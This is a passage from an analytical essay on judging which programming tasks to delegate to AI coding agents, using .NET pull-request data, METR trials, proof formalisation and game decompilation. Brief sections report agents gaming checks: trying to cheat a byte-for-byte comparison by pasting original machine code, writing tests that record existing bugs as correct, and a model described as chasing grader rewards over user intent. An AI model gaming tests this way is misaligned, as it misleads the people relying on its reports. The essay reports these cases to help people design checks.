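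Stephen Toub, the engineer who wrote the account, had reached a similar view in October 2025, when he spent an hour on his phone assigning more than 20 issues to the agent. In one, he had already guessed the cause of a fault and described the likely fix. The agent confirmed the guess, made the change and added a test, and his review took about ten minutes. Another issue, replacing part of a security-related function on Windows, raised design questions across several operating systems, and the team gave up on it after more than 20 commits. Toub concluded that the agent was excellent at well-specified changes, very good at investigating problems, and relatively poor at designing solutions.

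### Why the number of lines is a poor guide

Success also varied with the size of the change. The maintainers merged 80% of decided pull requests of up to 10 lines and 77% of those with 11 to 50. The rate fell to 64% at 101–500 lines, then rose to about 72% above 1,000. The fall is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the rise may be, since only 32 of the decided pull requests were that large.

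Microsoft suggests that the largest changes did better because they were often carefully defined, mechanical jobs. METR's definition of a task helps explain why this could be so. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a person could easily divide them up. One of the agent's .NET changes removed obsolete settings from 112 files, deleting 2,404 lines, but the decision in each file was small and much the same as in the last. However, the agent at first searched only part of the codebase, and Toub had to tell it to search the rest.

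A small change can also be a long task. At the birthday party, Toub gave the agent a subtle bug in a part of the text-searching code he did not know well. He thought finding it by hand could have taken him from a few hours to a day. The agent's fix was one line, plus tests, and he reviewed it in five minutes. Nobody knows the number of lines until the work is done, so the programmer has to judge the task's length by how much there is to find out and decide.

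### What a merged pull request leaves out

The 67.9% figure overstates p, because a merged change may have needed a lot of repair. Among 529 merged pull requests with complete histories, 158 needed no further commits after a person first commented. That is about one in five of all decided pull requests, merged or closed, so p as the formula strictly defines it was closer to 0.2 than to 0.68.

About a third of the agent's merged changes needed only one to three more commits, and the agent made most of the later commits in response to comments. But people added their own commits to 52% of the agent's merged changes, often because making a correction was quicker than explaining it. When a person had written the original change, someone else added commits in only 10% of cases. Reviewers left a median of 10 comments on the agent's merged changes and 7 on people's.

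The pull requests with human commits succeeded 86% of the time, compared with 55% for those without. Maintainers are more likely to spend time on a change they already want to keep, so the difference doesn't prove that stepping in turns a weak result into a successful one.

The 253 closed pull requests weren't all bad work either. An AI model classified them by reason for closure, labeling 112 as drafts that had expired after 30 days without activity and 41 (5% of all decided pull requests) as having taken the wrong approach. Without the expired drafts, the success rate would be 79%. But some of those drafts may have expired because a maintainer glanced at them and lost interest, so 79% is probably too high.

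After merging, the maintainers reverted (undid) 3 of the agent's 535 changes (0.6%) and 33 of the 4,251 others (0.8%). With only three reverts, the agent's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1% to 1.6%. A faulty change can also cause trouble for a long time before anyone reverts it.

A short description also doesn't shorten the review. On a flight in January 2026, Toub used his phone to open nine pull requests, seven of which the team later merged. Each needed 30 to 60 minutes of careful reading, so a few hours of typing instructions created five to nine hours of review, much of it for his colleagues.

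### Build access and written instructions

The agent's first weeks in the runtime went badly. Nobody had told it how to build the software (turn the source code into a program that runs), and a firewall blocked the packages it needed. It publicly proposed fixes that it could not build or test, and people on Hacker News and Reddit mocked the results.

The team opened the firewall and wrote a file of instructions that the agent reads before every task. The success rate was 38.1% before the first of these changes and 69% afterwards. Toub concludes that preparation matters more than the model.

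The evidence supports a weaker claim. The 38.1% rate comes from at most 24 pull requests, the total the team opened in May 2025. Over the following months, the agent also gained better models and the maintainers learned which tasks to give it. The timing does favour Toub's explanation, because the rate had already reached 69% in June, though on only 13 pull requests. From January to March 2026 it was about 71%. Better models therefore made little difference to the rate, unless the team was giving the agent harder work as it improved, which is quite possible.

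The instruction file changes how the programmer should count S. It contains information that every task needs, such as which build commands to run and which tests apply only to Windows. If a team spent 40 hours writing it, that would be less than three minutes for each of the 878 pull requests. The same effort would be hard to justify for a codebase where an agent does five tasks a year.

### Newer and older codebases

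Microsoft gives figures for six other .NET projects over the same ten months. One of them, a software kit the team started in spring 2025, had a success rate of 77.3%. The agent's pull requests there took a median of 17 hours from opening to completion, compared with 50 in the runtime. People added commits to 33% of those pull requests, compared with 45% in the runtime.

The other projects don't show a consistent advantage for new code. Aspire, which Microsoft began in 2023, had the lowest rate of the seven, at 64.8%. Roslyn, which contains the compilers for two programming languages and has decades of history, reached 74.7%.

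Task clarity may explain part of the kit's result. The kit implements the Model Context Protocol, a published specification for how AI applications connect to other software, so many of its tasks came with a written description of what the code should do. But the kit, at about 106,000 lines, is also far smaller than the runtime, so comparing the two cannot separate the effect of clarity from the effects of size or age.

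### What the choice of tasks does to the figures

Maintainers chose every task in the record, which makes the agent look both better and worse than it was. They kept much of the hardest work for themselves, including most of the work on the runtime's C++ code, where the agent made more mistakes and could not test on Windows. They carefully selected the few C++ tasks they did hand over, and Microsoft calls the resulting success rates deceptively high. A programmer who assigned issues at random should expect a success rate below 67.9%.

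On the other hand, the maintainers often used the agent to try out ideas. If an idea didn't work, the agent's attempt counted as a failure, whereas a person trying the same idea might never have opened a pull request. For both reasons, the gap between 67.9% and 87.1% does not measure a difference in skill.

Maintainers' choice of which tasks to delegate probably also narrows the gaps in success rate between kinds of work. If they delegated only the performance tasks that looked most promising, 54.5% is too high for performance work in general. A programmer whose team chooses tasks differently will get different rates from the same agent. Within the runtime, individual users' success rates ranged from the low 30s to the low 80s, and the variation had more to do with the tasks they assigned than with their experience of the tool. The ten heaviest users had a success rate of 69.2%, and the other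 sixty had 66.1%.

### Knowing the subject

A person can clearly describe only what she understands. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude read each transcript and rated the user's expertise in the task on a five-point scale. This expertise is separate from programming skill, so an accountant who has never used Python but knows exactly which rules a script must enforce counts as an expert on that script.

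Claude also judged whether each session had succeeded. The strictest measure, verified success, required hard evidence such as passing tests or a commit that matched the request. Novices achieved it in 15% of sessions, and people with at least intermediate expertise achieved it in 28–33%. By a looser measure that included partial success, the figures were 77% and 91–92%. These comparisons control for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the subject and whether the user worked in software.

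Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate. Being a programmer mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. Expertise helped most when something went wrong. After a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5–7% for people with more expertise.

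These results fit the advice to delegate within one's own subject, but they are partly circular. Claude judged users' expertise partly by how precisely they gave directions. A user who described a task clearly may therefore have been judged an expert, and the task may have succeeded because the description was clear. Claude also judged both expertise and success from the same transcript, and Anthropic could not see whether anyone later used the code. The figures do not cover unattended agents, where a user has less opportunity to notice and correct a misunderstanding.

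For a programmer who knows her own subject well, the study is useful for deciding who should write the request. If the invoice fix depends on what the tax accountant's file must contain, half an hour with the accountant may raise p more than the same time spent on the code.

### Rewriting a vague task

Describing the task in more detail is worthwhile if it takes less time than it saves in repairs. Ignoring any effect on checking, the extra S has to be smaller than the rise in p multiplied by R. If a repair takes 1.5 hours and a better description would raise p from 0.4 to 0.7, she can spend up to 27 extra minutes on it.

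One of the .NET pull requests shows how a request can sound precise and still be vague. An engineer wanted better tests for the library that signs and encrypts documents in XML, a text format for data. The engineer asked the agent to measure coverage, the share of the code that the tests run, and to add tests until it was as close to 100% as possible. The agent reached 71.8%. When the engineer asked for much more, it reached 74.7%, and when told to keep going until 90%, it stopped at 74.9%. Asking it to continue changed nothing, and asking it to concentrate on error paths, the code that runs when something goes wrong, brought coverage to 75.1%.

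The request set a numeric target but left out which untested code mattered, why the existing tests missed it, and what to do if no test could reach some of it. Most of the follow-up messages just repeated the target. After such cases, Microsoft advises naming the code that needs tests and requiring the agent to use a coverage tool instead of judging by eye.

The programmer could go further and split the job in two. She would first ask for a list of the untested paths in the library, each with an input that would reach it or the reason why none can, and no tests yet. This is an investigation, which the agent does well, and she can cross out whatever isn't worth testing. She would then assign one group of paths at a time, with instructions along these lines:

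- Add tests for the listed paths in the code that verifies signatures.
- Take the expected results from the published standard for XML signatures, not from what the code does now.
- Do not test the exact wording of error messages, and do not expose private code to make it easier to test.
- Finish when the coverage tool shows that the tests run every listed path, and report any path that they cannot reach.

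The .NET team did not report trying this version, but its middle two instructions come from the team's experience. The agent had sometimes written tests that treated an existing fault as correct behaviour. Error messages may be translated, so a test that checks their exact wording can pass on a computer set to English and fail on one set to Japanese.

Splitting a task reduces repair time, even though it makes a perfect first attempt less likely. On GPT-5's curve, a two-hour task has about a 53% chance of success and a half-hour task about 78%. If she divides the two-hour task into four independent half-hour pieces, the chance that all four succeed is 36%. But when a piece fails, she has only half an hour of work to redo. Redoing failures by hand would take her an average of 0.95 hours with the whole task and 0.45 with the pieces, so splitting saves time as long as the extra descriptions and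 checks take less than half an hour. Fithian's result suggests making the pieces no shorter than about 30 minutes.

For some tasks, nobody yet knows what the result should be. A quick attempt by an AI agent can help settle the specification. One issue on Toub's list proposed that .NET should reject certain odd-looking search patterns that it had always accepted. The agent made the change neatly, but it had to alter several existing tests, and those tests showed that earlier developers had meant the patterns to work. Toub closed the pull request and the issue, and estimated that the attempt had saved him several hours of investigation.

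## Judging how easily the result can be checked

A clear description makes a good result more likely, but the programmer still has to check it. She estimates V, the time checking will take her, and how much the check will reduce q, the added chance that a fault slips past her. If she checks the result herself, reducing q increases V, because careful reading is slow. If a computer checks it, V can stay small however large the result is. This largely explains how agents have finished some enormous projects while people still have to correct the agents' 20-line bug fixes.

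### Why some results are cheaper to check than to produce

Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes a while by hand, but checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes one multiplication. Many programming tasks are also easier to check than to do. An agent may read thousands of lines of code to find out why an invoice total is a cent too low, but the programmer can confirm the fix for that invoice by generating the invoice again.

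Some results take about as long to check as to produce. If an agent reports that no other part of the codebase uses the old date format, a developer can only be sure by searching the codebase again. A report that a program has no security faults has the same problem. Research plans are even harder to check, because the facts that would show whether they are right don't exist yet.

Asking for evidence along with the answer sometimes helps. She can request a list of every place where the code prints a date, with the format used there, instead of a bare "no other uses". She can then look up a few entries in the code and see whether the list includes the places she already knows about.

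A check is worth doing if it takes less time than it saves on average. The chance that a fault gets through is the chance that the result contains it, multiplied by the share of such faults that the check misses. In the payments example, AI help added a 0.01 chance of a fault that would take 400 hours to fix. An extra check that caught half of those faults would save 0.01 × 0.5 × 400 = 2 hours on average, so it is worth doing if it takes less than two hours.

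### What each kind of check misses

| Check | How it works | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | A program verifies every logical step of a proof | A theorem or definition that doesn't express what people meant |
| Comparison with a reference program | A computer compares the new program, or its output, with an existing one | Inputs nobody tried, faults in the old program, unreadable code |
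| Test suite | A computer runs the code on chosen inputs and compares the output with expected answers | Anything nobody wrote a test for, and wrong expected answers |
| Expert reading | Someone who knows the subject reads the result | Faults that look right, and those a tired reader skips |
| Waiting | People use the result and report problems | Faults nobody notices or reports |

The table lists checks from most to least reliable, but each is reliable only for the question it tests, and the checks at the top test narrow questions. A proof checker can't show whether a theorem was worth proving, and a test suite can't show whether a colleague will understand the code, so expert reading is still useful after the automatic checks pass. Waiting comes last because the fault is already in use by the time a customer complains, so waiting doesn't reduce q at all.

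Two checks are better than one only if they fail for different reasons. If tests miss 20% of faults, a reader misses 30%, and their misses are unrelated, together they miss 6%. If the reader tends to overlook the same faults as the tests, together they could miss as many as 20%.

### Why automatic checks allow long tasks

Suppose a project has 380 pieces and an agent gets each one right 99% of the time. Without checking, the chance that all 380 are right is about 2%, and later pieces may depend on a wrong one. If a computer checks every piece as soon as it is finished, the agent can redo the few that fail before building on them.

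An automatic check also lets an agent retry without using up the programmer's attention. If she has to read every attempt, an agent with a low success rate is useless to her. With the check, an agent that succeeds on one attempt in 20 has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 60, and she looks only at the attempt that passes. This assumes that the attempts are independent, but a model will fail on some pieces every time, and a person then has to step in.

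### A 15,000-page proof

The largest project of this kind concerns groups, the mathematical objects that describe symmetry, such as the set of rotations that leave a cube looking the same. The classification of finite simple groups lists all the building blocks of finite groups. About 100 mathematicians proved the list complete in more than 500 articles totaling roughly 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of AI agents to rewrite the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. The rewrite took 24 days and produced 43.1 million lines.

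People did a lot of the work around the agents. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, credits 31 contributors and reproduces the plan the agents started from, which has 108 milestones and draws on 139 papers and books. According to a Chinese news report, Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), the system split the work into about 380 smaller tasks.

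The project also supports ranking proof checkers above expert reading, because it exposed errors in the published proof. Most were minor, such as misprints and missing conditions, but Axiom counts 34 noteworthy departures from the published record that needed resolving. The most serious concerned a step called the Unbalanced Group Theorem. According to Huxiu, the team found a group that disproves a key claim in a proof of this theorem that had been in print since 1986. They worked with the group theorists Lyons and Solomon to close the gap with a new theorem.

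Lean does not check whether the final theorem means what mathematicians mean by the classification. The theorem's list of groups needs definitions for two familiar families, sixteen more infinite families and 26 exceptions. If a definition included groups that don't belong, the theorem would be weaker than it looks, and Lean would still accept it. People therefore have to check the definitions and the final statement themselves, but they can leave the proof to Lean.

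The agents also began with a proof that people had already written. So did Claude when it translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a famous statement about whole numbers, into Lean. Udinmwen (2026), in *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code*, reports that this took 11 days with limited human guidance. Neither project shows that an agent will do as well when nobody knows what the finished work should contain.

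### A game rebuilt from the finished program

Few programmers can check their work with a proof checker, but many have an older program to compare it with. For example, hobbyists decompile video games by starting from the machine code that players bought and writing source code that does the same thing. In the strictest version, they compile their code with the original compiler and settings, and the result must match the original byte for byte. A program that matches completely will behave like the original on every input, including untested ones.

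TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* explains that decompiling video games suits agents because they can get a clear pass or fail as often as needed, without a person grading each attempt. Volunteers used to need years for a moderately sized game. In October 2026 decomp.dev, a site that tracked their progress, announced that it was closing because AI had broken the community side of the hobby. Koebler (2026), in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, reports that the site's administrator told readers AI speeds up the work significantly when it has the right guidance, human input and code reviews. Many of the recent successes also owe a lot to earlier volunteers, since AI is often finishing the last part of projects that people had worked on for five or six years, according to TechSpot.

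*500+ Billion Tokens Later* (Heumann, 2026) shows what happens with and without the comparison. It describes three months of rebuilding the first-person shooter Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2. In the first month, three agents wrote code while a fourth reviewed it, and they covered about 80% of the game. The rebuilt game started, showed its main menu and loaded maps, and its code was very readable.

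The code was also wrong. Agents had invented some of the game's logic and left out other parts they considered unnecessary. They had replaced a simple memory lookup with a method that was orders of magnitude slower. The reviewing agent let many of these changes through, partly because it relied on the other agents' comments justifying them instead of checking the original. Heumann mainly blames the lack of a definition of "correct". The project aimed to modernise the game as well as copy it, so the reviewer could not tell a fault from an improvement.

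The team then added an automatic comparison with the original. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* reports that the rebuilt game now contains 99% of the original's functions and that 83% of them match byte for byte. Heumann says it is fully playable. He estimated the computing cost at about €1,200 with subscriptions, or at least $200,000 without them.

This was one project with no control group, and the team changed models and refined its instructions along the way, so the comparison may not explain all of the improvement. The first month is still good evidence that a program can start and look finished yet be wrong throughout.

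People supplied the goal, the comparison and a long document of working rules, which an hourly reminder made the agents reread. The comparison didn't show whether a function that failed to match was harmlessly different or badly wrong. It also counted the original's bugs and security holes as correct, and the team had to put off fixing them to concentrate on copying the game accurately. Matching bytes don't guarantee good source code either. Willison (2025) quotes Chris Lewis, who decompiles Nintendo 64 games, as wanting code that a programmer of the time could plausibly have written.

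A company replacing an old program can use the same kind of comparison, but not for new features, because there is nothing to compare them with.

### When the tests pass and the maintainers refuse

For most changes to software, the best automatic check is a test suite. To measure how reliable a pass is, METR asked four maintainers to review 296 AI-written changes to the open-source projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. The changes came from five models released between 2024 and late 2025 and addressed 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems scored by running tests. METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or an AI had written each change.

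Maintainers don't always agree, so METR also gave them 47 changes that people had written and the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR scaled the results to allow for this, and still found that the maintainers would not have merged about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. On average, the models' scores were 24 percentage points lower when the maintainers judged the work than when the tests did.

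Some rejected changes passed the tests but didn't fix the problem. Others fixed it but broke something else. Many worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. The reasons for rejection shifted with better models. Maintainers accepted hardly more changes from Claude Opus 4 than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but far more of Opus 4's rejected changes passed the tests and fell short only on code quality.

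Failing the tests was much more informative than passing them. METR had the maintainers review some failed changes for 27 issues, and they found an acceptable change for only one of those issues. A programmer with a similar test suite can therefore discard changes that fail without reading them, but she has to read those that pass.

These figures are probably too pessimistic for current work. The agents had one attempt each and no feedback, and METR thinks better instructions would solve many of the quality problems. The models are also more than a year old. On the other hand, the fixes were small (the human versions averaged about 17 lines), and the maintainers ignored whether the agents had written their own tests.

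### Choosing between research proposals

Some work has no automatic check. A research proposal may take a year to succeed or fail, and until then the only check is an expert's opinion. In *TASTE* (2026), published on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, Baig, Joren and Benton tested whether AI models could supply that opinion. The models chose between the AI safety proposals in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, and the researchers estimated that people would agree 77% of the time.

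Guessing would score 50% on average, and usually between 40% and 60% on 92 pairs, so even the best model had shown barely any skill. Newer models did no better, although models improved rapidly on checkable tasks over the same months. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November for *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance and two other new models scored near chance.

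If experts disagree with the labels almost a quarter of the time, paying for an expert's reading raises V but still leaves much of q.

Good writing makes AI output harder to judge. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares research proposals by six models with papers that people went on to publish. Experts who didn't know which were which found that the AI proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. Someone skimming a stack of proposals will notice the presentation first, so it would be better to ask for the cheapest early experiment that could show each idea doesn't work, and to judge the proposal by the result of that experiment.

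### How tests mislead

The most common fault in a test suite is that it covers too little. For example, a test that prints an invoice for 4 April cannot detect a swapped day and month, because both orders give 04.04. Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out in its review of coding benchmarks that programmers often write tests to confirm one particular change, and such tests may reject a different solution that works equally well.

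An agent that writes tests for its own code repeats its misunderstandings in them. Suppose the agent takes "German customers" to mean people with a German delivery address, when the shop means people who read the site in German. It will write both the code and the test on that assumption, and the test will pass. This matters because agents write many tests. In the .NET record, Microsoft found that test code made up 65.7% of the lines in the agent's merged changes, compared with about half in a sample of people's changes.

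A test can also record an existing bug as correct. An agent asked to add tests to old code may run the code and use whatever it outputs as the expected result. If the shop's code wrongly cuts off fractions of a cent, it calculates the 19% tax on a €9.99 item as €1.89 instead of €1.90, and the new test will expect €1.89. When a colleague later fixes the rounding, the test will fail, and she may well undo the fix.

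Finally, an agent may satisfy a test without doing the work. Tom's Hardware reports that Heumann's agents at first tried to cheat the byte comparison. An agent could do this by pasting the original machine code into the source file, which would produce a perfect match without reconstructing anything. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, as very good at pursuing what an AI grader will reward, which may differ from what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, but it agrees with what Heumann saw.

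If a test sometimes passes wrong results, unlimited retries make it more likely that one will get through, even if the agent isn't trying to cheat. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of being right and a 2% chance of being wrong but still passing. An agent that keeps trying until something passes will deliver a wrong result two times in seven.

### Deciding on the check before handing over the task

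The programmer should choose the check before she sees the result, because a result that looks finished makes it tempting to accept whatever check it happens to pass. For the invoice fix, she could proceed as follows:

1. List the faults that would matter. Here they are a wrong date on a German invoice, any change to other customers' invoices, and any change to the tax accountant's file.
2. For each fault, find the most reliable check that would catch it. The shop still has the old program, so she can run last month's orders through both versions. If 400 of 3,000 invoices went to German customers, exactly those 400 should differ, and only in the date. The tax file should be identical.
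3. Try out the check. It should fail on the current code, which still prints the American order. She should also swap a day and month in the tax file on purpose and make sure that the comparison notices.
4. Keep the check out of the agent's reach. The agent can run the comparison but not edit it, and it must report any existing test that it wants to change. She reads those changes first, since they may show that the old behaviour was intentional.
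5. Estimate the reading that remains. The comparison cannot tell her whether the code is clear or whether the agent put it in a sensible place, so she allows ten minutes for that.

An agent can write the comparison script, as long as she tests it with the planted fault. She would need a similar check even if she made the edit by hand, so the extra reading is the only checking work that AI help adds.

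If the only way to detect a serious fault on her list is to wait for customers to complain, she can split the task and hand over only the part she can check. If the task can't be split, she should compare how long a careful expert reading would take with how long the whole job would take by hand. If the two times are close, she may as well do the work herself, since she will at least understand the result.

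## Judging how much the task depends on the surrounding system

A task can be clear and easy to check but still a poor one to hand over, because it depends on knowledge of the surrounding system that the programmer has and the AI lacks. She can do the task quickly by hand, so H is small. To hand it over, she has to explain what matters about the system, which makes S large, and she will probably forget to mention something, which lowers p. The change to familiar code in the earlier table lost time for these reasons. The numbers in that example were invented, but METR has measured real tasks of the same kind.

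### The early-2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers of large open-source projects. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and were about ten years old. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years and had each made about 1,500 commits.

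They first listed real bugs, features and other jobs they wanted to work on, splitting any likely to take more than two hours. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and then a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on it. Because the list came before the flip, nobody could appear more productive by breaking jobs into smaller pieces after being allowed to use AI.

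When a task was randomly assigned to allow AI, developers could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a chat window and an early agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. All the developers recorded their screens and submitted their finished work for the project's usual review. The hours they reported include time spent on any changes the reviewer requested.

The 246 tasks averaged two hours. They took 19% longer when developers could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), which adds about 23 minutes to a task that takes two hours without AI. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%. Economists predicted savings of 39%, and machine-learning experts predicted 38%.

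The raw gap between the two groups of tasks was 34%, but the tasks that drew AI happened to look slightly harder in the developers' forecasts. The researchers adjusted for this with a regression:

log T = a + b·A + d·log F + u

T is the time the task took, A is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, F is the forecast time without AI, and u is the remaining variation. The effect of AI is exp(b) − 1, which came to 0.19, meaning tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Adjusting for F works because developers predicted task times fairly well, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times, even though they misjudged AI's effect.

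The interval comes close to zero, and 16 people is a small group. But several other ways of calculating the effect also gave a slowdown, including one that used the length of the recordings instead of the reported hours.

### Where the time went

The researchers labelled 84 hours of usable video from 74 tasks, noting what developers were doing in steps of about ten seconds. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and were idle somewhat more. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output, about 4% waiting for it, and some time writing prompts.

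If a task takes 100 minutes by hand and 119 with AI, those shares come to about 11 minutes of reviewing and 5 of waiting. Together they are less than the 19 extra minutes, and AI also saved time on writing code, so the total losses were more than 19 minutes. Prompting, idle time and other small losses must make up the rest. These scattered losses are easy to overlook, which may be one reason the developers thought they had saved time.

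Developers using Cursor accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. One spent at least an hour using AI to try to solve a problem, then undid everything and wrote the change by hand. Three-quarters said they read every line of AI-written code, and more than half said they often had to make major changes to it.

### Five likely causes

Becker and colleagues considered 20 possible explanations for the slowdown. They judged five likely to have contributed, found the evidence unclear for nine and found evidence against six.

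| Likely cause | Main evidence | Weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Too much optimism about AI | Developers expected and later reported savings while losing time | Explains why they kept using AI, but not where the time went |
| Familiarity with the project | The slowdown was larger on kinds of task they knew well | Self-ratings, from the later half of the trial only |
| Large, complex codebases | Developers described stray edits and new errors | No small projects to compare with |
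| Unreliable AI | Developers rejected most suggestions | No more reliable tool to compare with |
| Unwritten knowledge | Developers said AI missed things they knew | Interviews and notes only |

Familiarity, size and unwritten knowledge all concern how much a task depends on the surrounding system, but the trial provides numbers only for familiarity. Before each task, developers rated their experience with that type of work and how much they would need to look up. AI slowed them more on tasks where they had the most experience and on tasks where they expected to look up the least. However, experience with a type of task, such as writing tests, is only partly the same as knowing a codebase.

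The researchers warn that the trial was too small for reliable comparisons between subsets of tasks. When a team tests 20 explanations on 246 tasks, chance alone can make some of the explanations look right. The trial is therefore good evidence that these developers lost time, but much weaker evidence about the cause.

Lack of practice with Cursor probably didn't cause the slowdown, since developers who had used it before slowed down about as much as those who hadn't. The one developer with more than 50 hours of practice worked faster with AI, but one person is too small a sample to conclude much from.

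### What the AI did not know

Unwritten knowledge is what experienced people know about a system but that isn't recorded anywhere an AI can read. One participant in the trial said that developers knew what data their code would have to handle, while "the model doesn't know the data". It could not tell that a line had to stay because of an unusual compatibility issue with older versions. Another participant said AI often behaved like a new contributor and made edits in the wrong place.

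A third participant was the only active maintainer of jsdom, a project of just over a million lines that reproduces much of a web browser in JavaScript. He did nine tasks with AI and ten without. One performance problem he expected to solve in half an hour took more than four hours with AI. But he also misjudged some of the tasks he did by hand, so this one overrun is weak evidence that AI slowed him down.

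He was most surprised by how badly the agent matched the project's style. He wanted each new test to include a link to the bug it covered, but the agent left the links out even though the neighbouring folders were full of tests that had them. After he refined his instructions, it would write three or four good tests in a row and then go wrong again. Another model kept adding a constant that isn't in the current web standard, because older parts of the standard have similar constants. He found some of the repetitive tasks more engaging with AI, but he didn't think they went faster.

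Nearly everything he described was written down in the neighbouring tests or in the standard. The agent had failed to use information it could read, and a better agent can overcome that. But the odd case of compatibility may not be recorded in any file, so even an agent that reads them all perfectly would have no way to detect it.

### What better agents change

The 19% figure is out of date. METR's later data point towards a speed-up, but its size is hard to measure because many developers no longer wanted to do half their tasks without AI. Knowing which of the five causes remain is now more useful than the figure itself.

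Of the obstacles to using AI on an existing codebase, the AI's unreliability has shrunk the most. Even in 2025, Becker and colleagues found early signs that an agent working alone could often get the core of a task right on several of the trial's projects, but would leave out tests and documentation or break style rules. The size of the codebase also matters less than it did, because agents can now search it themselves. In the 14-million-line .NET runtime, an agent found a one-line fix that might have taken Stephen Toub a day.

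Familiarity still matters, because improving the agent does not raise H. But a better agent can make the work worth handing over. In the earlier example, the programmer loses 0.2 hours by handing over a change to familiar code. Suppose a newer agent finds most of the context itself, so that S falls from 0.5 hours to 0.1 and p rises from 0.4 to 0.8. Specifying, checking and repairing now take 0.1 + 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.2 hours, so she gains 0.8 hours. Checking takes up most of the 1.2 hours, and she still needs to do it because the agent may lack information that she has.

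Unwritten knowledge is the cause that better agents do the least to remove. They can recover some of it from old tests and past commits, and they can ask questions, but someone has to know that a question is worth asking. Over-optimism is an error in people's judgment, so better agents don't correct it either, though they may become good enough to meet people's expectations.

In *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026), developers at a robotics company tried an agent on two focus days. They did not complete more tasks, finish faster or produce better functionality with it. The agent did worst on the tasks closest to the researchers' own earlier work, where they had expected it to do best. Generating matrices for a robot's movements was the only task where the agent matched or beat working without AI on both days. That code is highly repetitive, and the developers already understood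 it. The trial was short, and the researchers expect results to improve with training and experience.

### New code and mature code

Programmers often describe dependence in terms of age. In a new codebase there is little to know and little to break, whereas a mature one has years of decisions in it. A research group at Stanford tested this with data from private companies. AI Engineer's *Does AI Actually Boost Developer Productivity?* (2025), the record of a conference talk, gives the group's estimates of how much AI raised the output of 136 teams at 27 companies:

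| | Simple tasks | Complex tasks |
|---|---|---|
| New codebase | 30–40% | 10–15% |
| Mature codebase | 15–20% | 0–10% |

The group had panels of 10 to 15 experts judge code changes, then trained a model to imitate their judgements. It measured output by the model's scores for every change, not by counts of commits or lines. Even so, estimating output with a model is very different from timing a task.

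In this table, the gain depends on the complexity of the task as well as the age of the codebase. Using the midpoint of each range, the gain in a new codebase is about 22 points smaller for a complex task than for a simple one. For a simple task, the gain is about 17 points smaller in a mature codebase than in a new one. A simple task in mature code therefore gains more than a complex task in new code, and someone who judged by age alone would rank those two in the wrong order.

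These figures are rough guides, as the group says. In the September 2025 slides for *Will AI Replace Software Engineers?*, Denisov-Blanch (2025) reports a 35–40% gain for simple tasks in new code and dates the data to the first quarter of that year, before most teams had coding agents. The teams weren't randomly assigned to use AI. The talk also includes a curve in which the gain shrinks as a codebase grows from a thousand lines to ten million, but the speaker describes it as illustrative, so it isn't a measurement.

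The apparent effect of age may also come partly from programming language, if old codebases more often use languages that models handle badly. The same slides put the gain for complex tasks at 10–15% in popular languages such as Python and Java, and at between −5% and 5% in less common ones such as COBOL, which many old banking systems use.

No later study has settled the matter. *Vibe Coding* reports that none of the research it reviews separates AI's effect on productivity by codebase age. It calls for a randomised comparison of identical tasks in new codebases and in ones five to ten years old. That would be difficult to run, because much of the difficulty of a task in an old codebase comes from work that has no equivalent in a new one.

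### When age is a poor guide

Among Microsoft's .NET projects, the agent did better in decades-old Roslyn than in the much newer Aspire. Old software can also be unusually self-contained. For example, the video games that hobbyists decompile may be twenty years old, and the finished program contains everything an agent needs to know about how the game behaves.

New code, however, can depend heavily on the surrounding system. *One Developer Is All You Need* (Vilas Boas, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) describes a digital signature platform at Itaú Unibanco, a large Brazilian bank. One engineer, working with AI agents, built much of it from scratch in new repositories. But it had to exchange data with the bank's older systems, and nobody had documented all the rules those systems relied on. When a specification left out such a rule, the agents wrote code that broke it. This was the most frequent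 source of rework, and the rework took more effort than a fuller specification would have.

The project still finished in nine weeks, although the plan had allowed four people eighteen weeks. Most of the time saved came from removing meetings and handovers between people rather than from faster coding, so the result does not contradict METR's trial. The engineer had four years' experience of the bank's systems and could usually recognise a wrong result. The engineer was also one of the researchers, and one headline figure is inconsistent. The paper reports that effort per unit of complexity fell by 51%, from 8.93 hours to 2.2, but a fall from 8.93 to 2.2 is 75%. The finding about undocumented rules is more useful than the speed-up because it came from seeing what went wrong.

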